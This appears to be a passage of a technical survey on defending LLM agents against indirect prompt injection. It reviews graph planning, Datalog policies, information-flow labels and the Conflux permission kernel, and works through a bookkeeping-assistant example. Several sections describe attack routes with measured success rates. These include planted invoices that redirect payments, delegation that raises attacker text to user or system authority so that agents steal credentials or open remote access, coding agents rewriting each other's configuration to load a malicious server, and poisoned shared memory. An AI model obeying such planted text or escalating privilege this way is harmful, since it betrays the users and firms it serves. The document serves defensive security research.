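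A planning model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and trusted background information. It returns a graph in which each node is a tool call and each edge runs from one call to another that needs its result. The planner marks any argument that depends on an earlier call's result as unknown. The agent then works through the graph in order and fills in these arguments as results arrive.

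A strict version of this would stop the agent from following up on what it finds. An and colleagues therefore let the agent add calls during the run if they only read information, but never calls that change anything. They regard this as safe, but fetching a web page also counts as reading, and an attacker could get the agent to put private data in the address it requests.

The fixed graph can also fail when the attack uses the same tool as the user's task. If the user asks the agent to pay for an order, a planted instruction to transfer money can succeed by changing the recipient in the planned call, without adding a new one. IPIGuard prompts the model to write any instruction it finds in the data as a separate call. The harness does not execute that call but adds a false result marking it as successful. The model is then supposed to treat the instruction as finished and fill in the original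 call as the user intended.

Across four kinds of attack on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, average attack success fell from 13.16 to 0.69 per cent. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed barely changed, from 68.04 to 67.01 per cent. Under the attack used to measure costs, IPIGuard roughly doubled the running time. A further test of the components under that attack shows what each contributed:

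| Version of IPIGuard | Tasks completed without attacks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed graph only | 52.58% | 3.18% |
| With added read-only calls | 64.95% | 4.77% |
| With false results for planted instructions | 51.55% | 0.32% |
| With both | 69.07% | 0.64% |

The fixed graph provided much of the protection, since the undefended agent failed in 27.19 per cent of cases under the same attack. The remaining improvement depends on the model recognising instructions and separating them from the data. This does not help against a false account number presented as a plain fact, which contains no instruction.

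Open-ended jobs remain a problem, as they were for CaMeL. An and colleagues advise users not to ask an agent to read a to-do list and pay the bills on it, because a planted bill would then look like part of the request. The bookkeeping assistant's main task is similar because nobody knows beforehand how many invoices the inbox contains. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to agents that plan before acting, calls static plans brittle and recommends a model call after each step that can rewrite the plan. Fixing the plan in advance stops an attacker from influencing it, but the attacker can do so again if that model reads a stranger's text in the results.

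### Requiring a step before an action

IPIGuard does not specify which agent must act before which. FORGE, built by Palumbo and colleagues, can enforce such rules across several agents. Its graph has a node for every message, tool call and result, linked to the earlier events that may have influenced it. SEAgent's graph has one node per agent and does not record the order of the edges, so a message that the mail reader sent before opening the inbox would still appear to come from the inbox.

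FORGE's policies are in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for database queries. The firm could require the planner's involvement with a single rule:

```
Deny(a) :- Payment(a), not AssignedByPlanner(a).
```

The rule denies action `a` if `a` is a payment and the record contains no assignment for it from the planner. In FORGE, a denial overrides any rule that allows the same action, so the author does not have to predict which rule comes first. The operator chooses what happens when no rule applies.

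Palumbo and colleagues tested a rule of this kind in a system whose five agents assess whether a class of drugs is associated with a health outcome. An agent could query the US Food and Drug Administration's drug labels only after getting approval in its current session, and only for a user with the right role. When the rule was stated only in the prompt, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. When FORGE enforced it, they made none. FORGE blocked 40 attempts and returned the reason, after which the agents obtained approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions, and the average run took 67.3 seconds with FORGE and 59.4 without it.

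This experiment had no attacker, so it shows only that a harness can make careless agents follow a procedure. A hijacked agent could follow the same procedure if the approver granted every request. For the firm, the planner's assignment is useful because the planner has not read the emails.

A rule may also need to account for the combined effect of several actions. Ten payments of £900 could each be within a limit that a single payment of £9,000 would break. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a system that compares each request with what has already happened in the session, to catch permitted steps that together produce a forbidden result. In 949 AgentDojo cases, the share of tasks completed was 8.6 percentage points lower in one setting and 13.9 lower in the other.

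### How the rules go wrong

A correct rule can fail if a tool is mislabelled. In Ji and colleagues' labelling test, o1 underrated the sensitivity of the tool that opens web pages and labelled its action "read", where the annotators chose "execute". Either mistake alone would keep the policy against indirect prompt injection from blocking the tool.

People make such mistakes too, particularly when a strict label is inconvenient. Both of SEAgent's false alarms on API-Bank occurred when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool "trusted" in a real deployment. This would remove the false alarms, but it would also let an attacker's text through, because almost anyone can edit Wikipedia. A narrow exception for those tasks, with the user's approval, would be safer.

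A missing rule is harder to notice. SEAgent's policy against personal data theft blocks only the email-sending tool. If a firm adds a chat tool, that policy will not cover it, although its policy against indirect prompt injection may. *SPA* (2026), a paper on tracking information in agents that serve many requests, points out that guarantees built from separate tool policies depend on each policy being correct and complete.

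In a system that allows unmatched calls, a spelling mistake can disable a policy without warning if it creates a condition that can never be true. One of SEAgent's printed policies refers to a tool's "integrality", while the published grammar recognises only "integrity", although the test results suggest that the software handled this correctly. A system that refuses unmatched calls would be more likely to reveal such a mistake, because legitimate work would stop.

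The record can also have gaps. FORGE cannot check actions that bypass the points where it intercepts calls, such as when an agent's code opens a network connection directly. If FORGE fails to record that one event influenced another, a rule about that influence will not apply.

A permitted path can still carry a harmful argument, such as the attacker's ID that CaMeL accepted in the smart home. SEAgent's rules can check an argument's text, for example by requiring an email address at a particular domain, but they cannot determine which of two well-formed IDs belongs to the owner's daughter.

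Rules about where an argument came from can reduce successful attacks while blocking fewer legitimate tasks. Palumbo and colleagues tested a second policy on AgentDojo. This policy checks whether the user requested the action's effect and whether its target comes from an acceptable source. With it, 57.3 per cent of tasks succeeded, compared with 32.2 per cent under the policy that judged the whole context. Attack success was nearly the same, at 1.7 per cent with the second policy and 1.5 per cent with the whole-context policy, down from 25.2 per cent with no defence.

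For the bookkeeping assistant, the fifth design step is a list of permitted transfers. The harness identifies the sender itself and refuses anything that is not on the list:

| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Planner | The request comes through the firm's own application |
| Planner | Mail reader | Once, at the start of a run |
| Mail reader | Report store | Every field passes the harness's checks |
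| Report store | Planner | Only the status |
| Planner | Payment agent | One assignment for each accepted invoice report |
| Report store | Payment agent | Only the supplier and the amount |
| Payment agent | Payment tool | One payment per assignment, within a weekly total set by the owner |
| Planner | Records agent | Only after a report containing a new account number |
| Report store | Records agent | Only the supplier and a reference to the new number |
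| Records agent | Tool that edits supplier records | The owner approves the change |

The mail reader can no longer give the payment agent orders, even if a new framework provides a way to send them. But the dishonest supplier can email an invoice for £9,000, and the amount will reach the payment agent by the permitted route, though the weekly total limits the loss. The harness records the path as starting at the inbox, whoever wrote the email, so these rules give a supplier and a stranger the same power to trigger a payment.

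## Deriving permission from everyone who influenced an action

To treat a supplier differently from a stranger, the harness has to track who wrote each piece of data, even after an agent combines several pieces. Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, attaches a label to every item and calculates a new label for anything derived from it.

### How labels combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label. An integrity label shows how far an item can be trusted, and a confidentiality label shows who may see it. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. Combined data takes the stricter value of each label, so a report based on the owner's request and a stranger's email is untrusted.

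Labels can also be sets of people. Let W(x) be the people who may have written item x, and R(x) the people who may read it. For an item z derived from x and y,

W(z) = W(x) ∪ W(y) and R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

Suppose a firm's owner and accountant are allowed to read its payroll, and the owner and a clerk are allowed to read its supplier list. Only the owner is then allowed to read a summary of both files, but anyone who wrote to either file may have contributed to the summary.

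The harness cannot tell which parts of the context a model used, so it normally gives the output the combined label of the whole context. It checks this label when the model proposes a tool call. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if its label is trusted. The second allows a call that sends data only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers. Under the second policy, a planted instruction can still cause the model to send a message, but only to recipients permitted to read the data in it.

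### From f-secure to FIDES

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, called f-secure. A language model, the planner, writes one step at a time, and ordinary code, the executor, carries out each step. A security monitor lets the planner see only trusted results. In one example, a user asks the system to read emails about budgets and notify a manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The monitor shows the planner two emails from colleagues and withholds a stranger's email, which contains an instruction to send him the budgets.

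The paper proves a property called execution trace non-compromise. If two collections of data, Q₁ and Q₂, contain the same trusted items, then for every request q and every sequence of steps π,

Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂].

Changing the untrusted data does not change the probability of any plan. On InjecAgent, attacks on undefended systems succeeded 1.1 to 67.4 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the attack setting. None succeeded against f-secure, but the test treated every tool result as untrusted, so no attack reached the planner.

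Costa and colleagues object that, despite the proof, the working system lets untrusted data affect plans indirectly, but they do not say how. One possibility is that f-secure calls the planner for a new step whenever a step fails, and untrusted data can cause a failure.

Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, lets the planner choose whether to read untrusted data. When a tool returns a result, the harness compares each field's label with the label of the planner's context. It shows the planner any field that would leave the context's label unchanged and stores the others in variables, as in the Dual LLM pattern. The planner can pass a variable to a tool, query a quarantined model about it, or open it. Opening an untrusted variable makes the whole context untrusted, after which the harness blocks consequential tool calls.

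FIDES can also include a data type in the label. A policy could then accept a yes-or-no answer taken from an untrusted email but reject free text from the same email. The experiments did not include the mechanism that enforces these types, so they did not test this feature. The formal guarantee for confidential data, explicit secrecy, covers data that an agent passes on directly but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools.

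On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with them on. These counts exclude some cases that AgentDojo scored as successes, such as attempted calls that a policy blocked and attacks that changed only an answer's wording. The next table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

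| Tasks | GPT-4o, no policies | GPT-4o, policies | GPT-4o, FIDES with policies | o1, policies | o1, FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Hiding untrusted data in variables let the agent do some of the work that the policies had blocked, especially with the stronger model. Banking remained difficult because many of its tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it, which FIDES blocks by design.

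The count of zero attacks depends partly on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a firm cannot know in advance which fields attackers will use. In the banking tasks, a transaction's subject line counted as untrusted and its amount as trusted, even though the sender chooses the amount. In one case, the agent changed the user's password because a transaction looked suspiciously large. A stranger might be able to trigger the same change with a large transfer.

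The payment policy also leaves a gap because it checks that the planner's context was trusted when it chose to pay, but ignores the labels of the arguments. A planner could have a quarantined model extract an account number from a forged email, then pay into that account without opening the email itself. Costa and colleagues point out that a stricter policy could also require trusted arguments. For the bookkeeping assistant, that policy would also reject the amount on every genuine invoice.

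### The Conflux rule

A label with two values cannot express that a supplier may prompt one kind of payment and nothing else. Conflux, by Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, uses the set of principals as the label. It checks the organisation's existing access-control system for what each principal may do, so nobody needs to invent a separate scale of trust.

The decision rests with a kernel, a piece of code outside the model. Let A(d) be the recorded authors of item d, or ⊥ if the author is unknown. The principal context PC(e) of a run e combines the authors of everything the agent has read, and becomes unknown if any of them is. For an action a, the decision context adds Prov_arg(a), the principals behind the action's arguments:

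DC(e, a) = PC(e) ∪ Prov_arg(a).

The kernel permits a only if DC(e, a) is known and not empty, and

P(u, a) for every u ∈ DC(e, a),

where P(u, a) means that principal u currently has permission for a. If Perm(u) is the set of actions that u may perform, the run can do only what lies in the intersection of Perm(u) over everyone in the decision context.

The separate term for arguments addresses the gap in FIDES's payment policy. Even if the agent never opened the forged email, using the account number from it adds the sender to the decision context. This works only for arguments that the tool's definition marks as relevant to authority, so a developer who forgets to mark the account number reopens the gap.

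Adding a principal never enlarges the intersection. Biba's low-water mark works similarly, but it records only a level of trust, while Conflux keeps the principals' identities. No rule that uses only the decision context and the permission table can safely allow more than the intersection does. Separate checks cover reading, visibility, consent and argument values. Each can block an action that the kernel would permit, but none can substitute for a missing permission.

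### What the confinement theorem assumes

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that, under five conditions, no action escalates privilege as they define it. For each condition, the table shows how the firm could lose money if that condition failed.

| Condition | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Every action with an outside effect passes through the kernel and the separate checks | An agent with a command line contacts the bank directly |
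| The records name everyone who influenced the action, and derived items keep the authors of their sources | The mail reader stores its report under its own name, and the supplier vanishes from the record |
| The code really applies the intersection rule | A programmer checks whether any principal has permission, so the owner's permission alone is enough |
| The harness executes exactly the action it approved, under the permissions in force at that moment | A payment of £90 becomes £900 after the check, or goes out after the owner has revoked a permission |
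| The decision context is known and contains at least one principal | The kernel finds no principal without permission in an empty list, and allows a payment of unknown origin |

The proof goes through the run event by event. Reading an item adds its authors to the context, and a model call adds no authority. When the agent proposes an action, the first and third conditions ensure that everyone in the decision context has permission. The second ensures that this group includes everyone who actually influenced the action. The fourth ensures that the harness executes the approved action, and the fifth rules out an empty or unknown list.

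The proof is short because it relies heavily on its assumptions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt consider accurate provenance the most contestable assumption. The execution condition also relies on uncompromised software. The kernel issues a certificate that ties its approval to the action, the context and the current policies, but no secret key protects the certificate, so a hijacked executor could rewrite both the certificate and the action.

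The theorem covers several principals influencing one agent, but not agents that delegate to one another or collude. It also treats messages as disclosures, which its conclusion does not cover. In a divided system such as the bookkeeping assistant, the harness itself has to pass the authors' names from agent to agent.

Conflux has little experimental support so far. In the AgentDojo runs, small models only read data, so the runs did not test whether the kernel stops harmful actions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt acknowledge this and make no claim about how much legitimate work Conflux completes. Their other evidence comes from constructed cases and from finite models checked with two evaluators, SLED and SLED-V.

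### Whether a better detector could do the same job

A defence needs to check permissions because the text alone does not always show whether a request is authorised. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe two runs with the same text and the same request, but the text's author has permission only in the first. A deterministic defence that sees only the request and the model's internals must make the same decision in both runs, so it gets one of them wrong.

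The proof establishes that no such defence can block every unauthorised action and still allow every authorised one. The published proposition is slightly too strong. It states that no such defence can guarantee that it never admits an unauthorised action, but a defence that refuses everything can guarantee this, as the same paper acknowledges elsewhere.

A randomised defence has the same problem. If it allows the action with probability p, it wrongly blocks the action in the first run with probability 1 − p and wrongly allows it in the second with probability p. The two error rates add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other.

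If the harness instead adds a verified sender's name to the text, the inputs differ and the argument no longer applies, but the defence then relies on a record made outside the model. The harness must also prevent an attacker from typing a line that looks the same. Digital signatures have a similar dependency, because checking them requires a key from a trustworthy source.

The argument does not establish how often such pairs occur, and a detector may catch many crude attacks. However, a stranger can easily copy a supplier's invoice word for word. The same limit applies to Conflux. If the stranger forges the supplier's address and the harness records the supplier as the author, the kernel has to treat the two emails alike.

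Permission records also cannot replace the model. If the owner is allowed to pay either of two suppliers, the records do not show which one he meant.

### An invoice under the strict rule

At the firm, the owner may perform all three protected operations from the threat model, and nobody outside the firm may perform any:

- Perm(owner) = {pay into an account on file, pay into another account, change an account number}
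- Perm(supplier) = ∅
- Perm(stranger) = ∅

The owner asks the assistant to pay a supplier's invoice. Both people influence the payment, the owner by requesting it and the supplier by writing the amount, so the decision context is {owner, supplier}. The intersection of their permissions is empty, so the kernel refuses the owner's request even though the invoice is genuine.

The fields in the mail reader's report do not help. The harness has checked that the amount is a whole number within the permitted range, but the supplier still chose the amount. If the harness recorded itself as the amount's author, the kernel would allow the payment only because the record was wrong.

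Because the threat model treats payments into accounts on file as a separate operation, the firm can give suppliers a narrow permission to prompt those alone. The kernel then allows the following operations:

| Who influenced the action | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | All three | All three |
| Owner and supplier | None | Pay into an account on file |
| Owner, supplier and stranger | None | None |

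A genuine invoice now goes through, while an email from the same supplier still cannot change an account number.

### Other remedies

The narrow permission works in Conflux without an extension because the kernel reads the organisation's ordinary permission table. But the permission does not restrict the recipient, so a supplier could also use it to prompt a payment to a different supplier. The harness therefore needs its own rule that the payee must be the supplier who sent the invoice.

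Endorsement means that an authorised person declares a piece of untrusted data trustworthy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, compare it with approving individual actions. If an email lists ten jobs that each require a consequential call, the user can approve ten calls, or endorse the email once and let the agent do everything on the list. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES but also takes labels and policies into account when planning, so it can work around restrictions and ask for endorsement. On AgentDojo, it completed up to 9 per cent more tasks than FIDES without human help, and reduced the number of interventions by a factor of up to 1.9.

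Kolluri and colleagues measured interventions in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would approve each one. Under attack, endorsing a whole email would be riskier than approving ten separate calls, because an eleventh job planted in the email would gain the same trust as the other ten. The firm would do better to endorse only the amount.

In Conflux, endorsement can change an item's recorded author but cannot give anyone a new permission. If the owner endorsed the amount and the harness recorded him as its author, the kernel would allow the payment. But the record would omit the supplier, who also influenced the amount, so the confinement theorem would not apply. The payment's safety would depend on how carefully the owner had checked the amount.

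In FIDES, a system can refer a blocked call to a person, who may allow it. In Conflux, consent is one of the separate checks, so the owner's approval can't override the kernel's refusal of a payment. The firm can still also require approval for operations that everyone involved may influence.

With delegation, the owner could lend a supplier a limited permission, such as permission to prompt one payment before the end of the month. Conflux's design specifies who grants the permission, who receives it, what it covers and when it expires. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt checked this design on finite models, but the runtime rejects delegation, so the owner would have to change the permission table instead.

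Finally, the agent can sometimes act before it reads anything written by other people. If the owner asks the assistant to pay a fixed rent and the week's invoices, it can pay the rent before opening the inbox, when only the owner has influenced the run. Conflux includes a planning model that searches for such sequences, but its runtime planner is still a research prototype. Reordering doesn't help with the invoices, because the assistant needs the amount the supplier wrote to make each payment.

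| Remedy | Use in Conflux today |
|---|---|
| A narrow permission for suppliers | Works through the existing permission table |
| Endorsement | May change the recorded author, but grants no permission |
| Approval | Can block an action, but cannot authorise one |
| Delegation | Specified only; the runtime refuses it |
| Reading order | A finite planning model and a prototype planner |

### Why labels only tighten

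The narrow permission alone would not get any invoices paid, because a single mail reader reads the whole inbox. Once a stranger's email is in its context, the stranger counts as an author of every later report, and the mail reader can do nothing to change that. The kernel then refuses every payment based on those reports. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the extreme case label explosion, where every item carries every label and the labels become useless.

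More precise records reduce the problem. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three kinds of record on 351 constructed cases, without using a language model. Of the 208 tasks that someone could complete securely, the kernel refused 35 when the record listed everyone who might have written an item, and none when it listed only the actual contributors. Checking only the requester also allowed all 208, but it let through all 48 vulnerable cases.

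In practice, labels can be both too broad and incomplete. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that FIDES raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases where the untrusted text did not influence the result, and that it missed 25 of 30 flows that crossed between sessions or agents. The paper proposes a rival way of tracking influence, which may have biased the test, but both kinds of error are plausible when a system labels whole contexts and loses track of information that leaves them.

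Separate agents slow the spread of labels because each has its own context. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a simulation with no language model. Most of the experiments used tasks of 20 tool calls, in which some calls introduced a sensitive label. Agents kept every label they received and passed it on with their data. The researchers measured lost usefulness as the share of calls that introduced the sensitive label or ran while the agent held it.

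That share fell as the number of agents rose from 5 to 20, and fell further when the researchers assigned the sensitive tools to the same few agents. Layouts in which agents relayed data for one another did worse, because the relaying agents picked up labels from data they did not need. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, a layout with a central orchestrator lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal layout for each task, a hierarchy about 4 more and a ring about 3 more.

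Direct connections avoid this, but there are more of them to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. Labels also spread in the ideal layout, since some steps need sensitive results. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs a controlled way to remove labels. Their measure probably overstates the loss in a real system, where a policy would allow some of the calls that the measure counts as lost.

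In the sixth design step, the bookkeeping assistant uses a new mail reader for each email. The harness verifies the sender and records them as an author of every field in the reader's report. The payment agent for that invoice receives fields only from that report.

The planner needs a change too. It currently learns whether each report succeeded before it assigns a payment, so even that one-word status would bring every sender into its context. It now issues its instructions before any mail reader starts, and the harness applies them to each accepted report. The new permission table is:

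| Operation | Owner | Supplier on file | Anyone else | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay into an account on file | Yes | Yes | No | The payee sent the invoice, and the payment fits within the weekly total |
| Change an account number after approval | Yes | Yes | No | The supplier named in the change sent the email, and the owner approves after phoning him |
| Change an account number without approval | Yes | No | No | The owner enters the number himself |
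| Pay into any other account | Yes | No | No | The owner uses the bank's website |

A stranger can no longer trigger a payment with an invoice unless he defeats the sender check. A dishonest supplier can still overcharge the firm up to the weekly total, because he now has permission to prompt payments to himself. The harness can also lose track of authors when data leaves its records. If a clerk pastes a stranger's email into a supplier's notes field, the database will record the clerk as the author.

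## Keeping trust levels intact across delegation, shared files and organisations

A harness can lose track of who wrote the text in an agent's context. When one agent delegates a task to another, the harness builds a new context and chooses a label for the text it puts there. When two agents share a disk, one can write a file that the other's harness later loads. When a task passes to another company's agent, the record of who wrote what usually isn't sent with it. Each of these can connect trust domains that look separate in the design.

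### Text that gains authority through delegation

Many coding agents can start subagents to do part of a job. The main agent writes the task, and the harness places it in the subagent's context as a user message. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the main agent took the task from a file written by an attacker, the attacker's text changes from a tool result, which models learn to distrust, into a user request. The subagent cannot tell that the text came from a file, because the harness discarded its provenance.

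The paper distinguishes three levels of authority, with tool results at the bottom, user messages above them and system instructions at the top. Let L₀(c) be the level at which content c first entered any agent's context, and Lₖ(c) its level after the harness has carried it into k further contexts. The content has escalated if

Lₖ(c) > L₀(c).

This definition concerns the label on the text, so escalation can occur without any harmful action. Harm occurs when a model obeys text at the new trust level that it would have refused at the old one. In one case, Codex running GPT-5.5 read a request to start a server that would let an outsider run commands, identified the request as dangerous and refused. When the main agent passed the same request to a subagent, the subagent started the server.

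He and colleagues then tested six coding harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, against 13 attack objectives, such as stealing credentials, deleting a database and opening remote access. They allowed up to ten attempts at each objective.

| How the attacker's text reached the model | Objectives achieved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As a tool result, with three older injection techniques | 0 to 7 of 13, depending on the harness | Not reported per attempt |
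| Raised to a user message by delegation | All 13 on every harness | 31.7% to 100% of attempts; 97.3% on average once the text had been raised |
| Raised to a system instruction, harm not stated openly | All 13 on every harness | 80.3% of attempts on average |
| Raised to a system instruction, harm stated openly | 55 of 117 combinations of objective and configuration | Not reported per attempt |

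The 97.3 per cent figure excludes attempts in which the main agent never delegated the task. The printed averages imply about 204 attempts, of which 117 succeeded. In 82 of the 87 failures, the text never reached the higher trust level. Attempts in which it did reach that level almost always succeeded, so the moment of delegation is the best place for a control. A second model that reviewed proposed actions helped little, because it inferred the user's consent from the same mislabelled context.

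To issue system instructions, the attacker first had to get the agent to install a custom subagent, whose definition the harness then loaded as a system prompt. Installation succeeded in 46.2 to 100 per cent of trials, depending on the harness. The 80.3 per cent figure covers only what happened after installation, so the overall success rate was lower. Claude Code carried out none of the objectives when the instructions stated the harm openly.

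The comparison with older techniques does not isolate the effect of the label, because the subagent also received a short, plain task in a fresh context, without the earlier material that might have made a model suspicious. A fairer test would give a fresh subagent the same words marked as a tool result. The test of peer requests by Lupinacci and colleagues left a similar doubt. Whether or not the label influenced the subagent, it was false, so any rule that relies on it will give the wrong answer.

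Stored goals and scheduled tasks can cause the same problem as subagents. Some harnesses let an agent store a long-running goal or schedule a task for later, then return the stored text to the agent as a user message. He et al. tested four such features in three harnesses and achieved all 13 objectives with each.

### What else the harness loads

Delegation matters partly because it is common, but a harness can also promote text in many other ways. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* traced these in 12 coding harnesses. Its analysis tool put random strings into each suspected source and checked whether they appeared in the requests sent to the model. This confirmed 282 sources, 183 of which entered at the system level.

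Several harnesses automatically list a project's file names in the model's context, and some also include commit messages. Outside contributors to a public project can write both, so their text may arrive at the user or system level without an agent choosing to read it. Codex and Claude Code treat a project's instruction file as a user message, while Cline, OpenCode and several others treat it as a system instruction. A designer who moves an assistant from one harness to another can therefore change its trust levels without changing any files.

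The study next looked for routes by which an agent might copy text from a weaker source into a stronger one. It found 1,761 candidates, of which 1,121 would raise the text's level, 821 would make it apply more widely or for longer, and 181 would do both. To test a route, the tool planted an instruction in the weaker source and ran the agent. It then removed the original, restarted the agent on an unrelated task and checked whether the copy had any effect. With GPT-5.5, the copy reached the model on 1,315 routes and changed the agent's behaviour on 1,034. These figures establish that the routes exist, but they don't measure how often a model would do damage through them, because the planted instruction was harmless, such as adding a tag to an answer.

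### Keeping the label with the text

He and colleagues identify the problem but don't propose a fix. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* suggests loading fewer sources, filtering out instructions written to raise their own level, and publishing a context manifest. The manifest would list every source that a harness loads, with its level, its reach and the conditions under which it loads. Later versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline mitigate the reported attacks, but the measurements above come from earlier versions.

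These repairs make the problem smaller and easier to see, but a manifest doesn't block anything, and a filter works only if it recognises hostile text. The definition of escalation implies a stricter rule, which is that the harness should never give content a higher trust level than it started with without approval from someone authorised to give it. For text that a model wrote, the harness can assign the lowest trust level of anything in that model's context, as in Biba's low-water mark.

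The rule makes ordinary delegation difficult if applied literally. Once a main agent has read a single file, every task it writes counts as a tool result, and its subagents receive no instruction with the user's authority. A designer can avoid this by having the planner write assignments before any agent reads untrusted text, as the bookkeeping assistant now does. Where that is impossible, the harness can send the user's words as the instruction and everything else as data, much as multi-CaMeL separates its two channels. A third option is to ask the user to approve the delegated task, which adds another prompt.

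Even correct message labels do not identify the authors, and the firm's permission rules depend on who the authors are. When the harness starts a new agent, it has to attach its own list of authors to that agent's record. If it built the list from the message labels instead, a delegated task would appear to come from the owner alone.

### Agents that can change each other's settings

Separate contexts give little protection if agents can write to the same files. Programmers often run two coding agents on one project, for instance so that one can check the other's work. Each agent has project files that list its instructions, its permissions and the outside tool servers it may use.

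*Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a September 2025 post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated an attack that used GitHub Copilot to reach Claude Code. Planted text hijacked Copilot, which added a malicious server to Claude Code's configuration. The next time the programmer opened Claude Code, it loaded the new settings and ran the attacker's program. Claude Code could then change Copilot's settings in turn. After earlier reports, vendors had begun to require the user's permission before an agent overwrote its own configuration, but not before it overwrote another agent's files. Microsoft judged the demonstration not severe enough for an immediate fix but said it might improve its protections.

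The gap was still there six months later. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, found that Claude Code and Codex generally refused to weaken their own security settings, but each would weaken the other's. Each agent was a confused deputy because it had permission to write project files but did not understand what this particular file would do. Both detected the attack when they could see all of it, but not when each saw only its own part. Kaplan reports no success rates, so the experiment shows only that the attack was possible with the versions tested.

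A sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections available to a program, did not prevent the attack. Codex's sandbox made Codex's own configuration read-only but left the rest of the project writable, including the other agent's settings, because a coding agent has to edit code. The attack could work without breaking out of the sandbox, by leaving a changed file for an agent with wider permissions to load later.

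The earlier formula for the sources that can reach an agent counted only messages, so it misses this route. Let F(a) be the agents that can write to any file, memory or database that agent a's harness loads. The full set of sources is then

R(a) = S(a) ∪ ⋃ R(b), taken over all b in M(a) ∪ F(a).

A writable configuration file is even more dangerous because edits to it can also change T(a), the agent's list of tools. A system could therefore pass the designer's check that no agent combines untrusted text with harmful tools, then violate that rule after the next restart.

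### Separate disks, read-only settings and outside approval

Giving each agent its own file system removes the link that shared files create between agents. This suits the bookkeeping assistant, whose agents have no reason to exchange files. Coding agents usually need the same code, so each can work on its own copy, and ordinary software can transfer only the file types the job requires.

If agents must share a disk, the harness should mount all configuration as read-only, including the settings of agents that other people use. A short list of folders that an agent may write to is safer than a list of protected files, which is easy to get wrong because it must cover every product and every new version. Programs that run later, such as build scripts, need the same protection as settings.

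Some configuration changes are legitimate, so someone has to be able to approve them. That approval must come from outside the agents, for example through a sandbox that stops the write and prompts the user. Embrace The Red recommends that agents propose changes before making them, at least for the hidden files where programs tend to keep their settings.

Claude Code and Codex both support managed settings, which an administrator stores outside the project and which project files cannot override. Kaplan points out that these settings help only if someone installs and configures them for every agent that handles untrusted code, and neither product shipped with everything denied by default. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* found that 10 of its 12 harnesses let an agent change its own configuration when the user had switched off step-by-step approval, while the other two, Claude Code and Aider,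 still asked for approval.

Shared memory creates the same problem without any change to settings. Suppose the firm gave all its agents a common notebook to save repeated work. A mail reader could record a stranger's emailed claim that a supplier has moved to a new bank. The next week, the records agent would load the note as part of the assistant's own experience, with no sign that it came from a stranger. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites research in which agents could be more vulnerable to planted memories than to direct injection, because the model treated stored entries as established fact.

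The memory store should therefore keep each entry's authors and original trust level, and the harness should restore both when it loads the entry. Agents in different trust domains should have separate stores. Deleting the email that started the problem is not enough, because the copy in memory remains.

### Requests that cross between organisations

Inside one firm, the harness can identify each agent because it started them all. Once another company's agent is involved, neither side controls the other's harness, and each has to decide how much to believe. Surapani and colleagues give four conditions for a request between agents:

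- The caller can prove its identity, and the request names the intended recipient.
- The permission becomes narrower at each hop and is never simply copied.
- The receiver applies its own policy before accepting the task, and again before calling a tool.
- The two sides can link their records afterwards without revealing more than necessary.

A plain API key is weak proof of identity because it works for anyone who obtains it. A token tied to a private key is better because the caller must prove that it holds that private key. Naming the intended recipient prevents a company that receives a request from presenting it to another company.

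Narrowing permissions during delegation requires a token that can carry detailed limits. An ordinary permission to send email doesn't specify the recipient or the purpose. One older design, the macaroon, lets a holder add restrictions before passing the token on, such as a time limit, a task number or a maximum number of uses. The service that finally receives the token must still understand and enforce those restrictions. Surapani and colleagues found several recent proposals for agents along these lines, but describe their agreement as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. Practice lags further behind, and a 2026 survey they cite found that only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

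### A payment in three hops

Suppose the firm replaces its bank tool with a payment company that has its own agent. The owner sets a weekly total of £10,000 and asks the planner to pay the invoices, including one from Supplier 12 for £900.

| Hop | Permission passed on |
|---|---|
| Owner to planner | Pay suppliers on file for this week's invoices, up to £10,000 in total |
| Planner to payment agent | Make one payment for an accepted invoice, to the supplier who sent it |
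| Payment agent to the payment company's agent | Pay £900 to Supplier 12, once, within the next hour |

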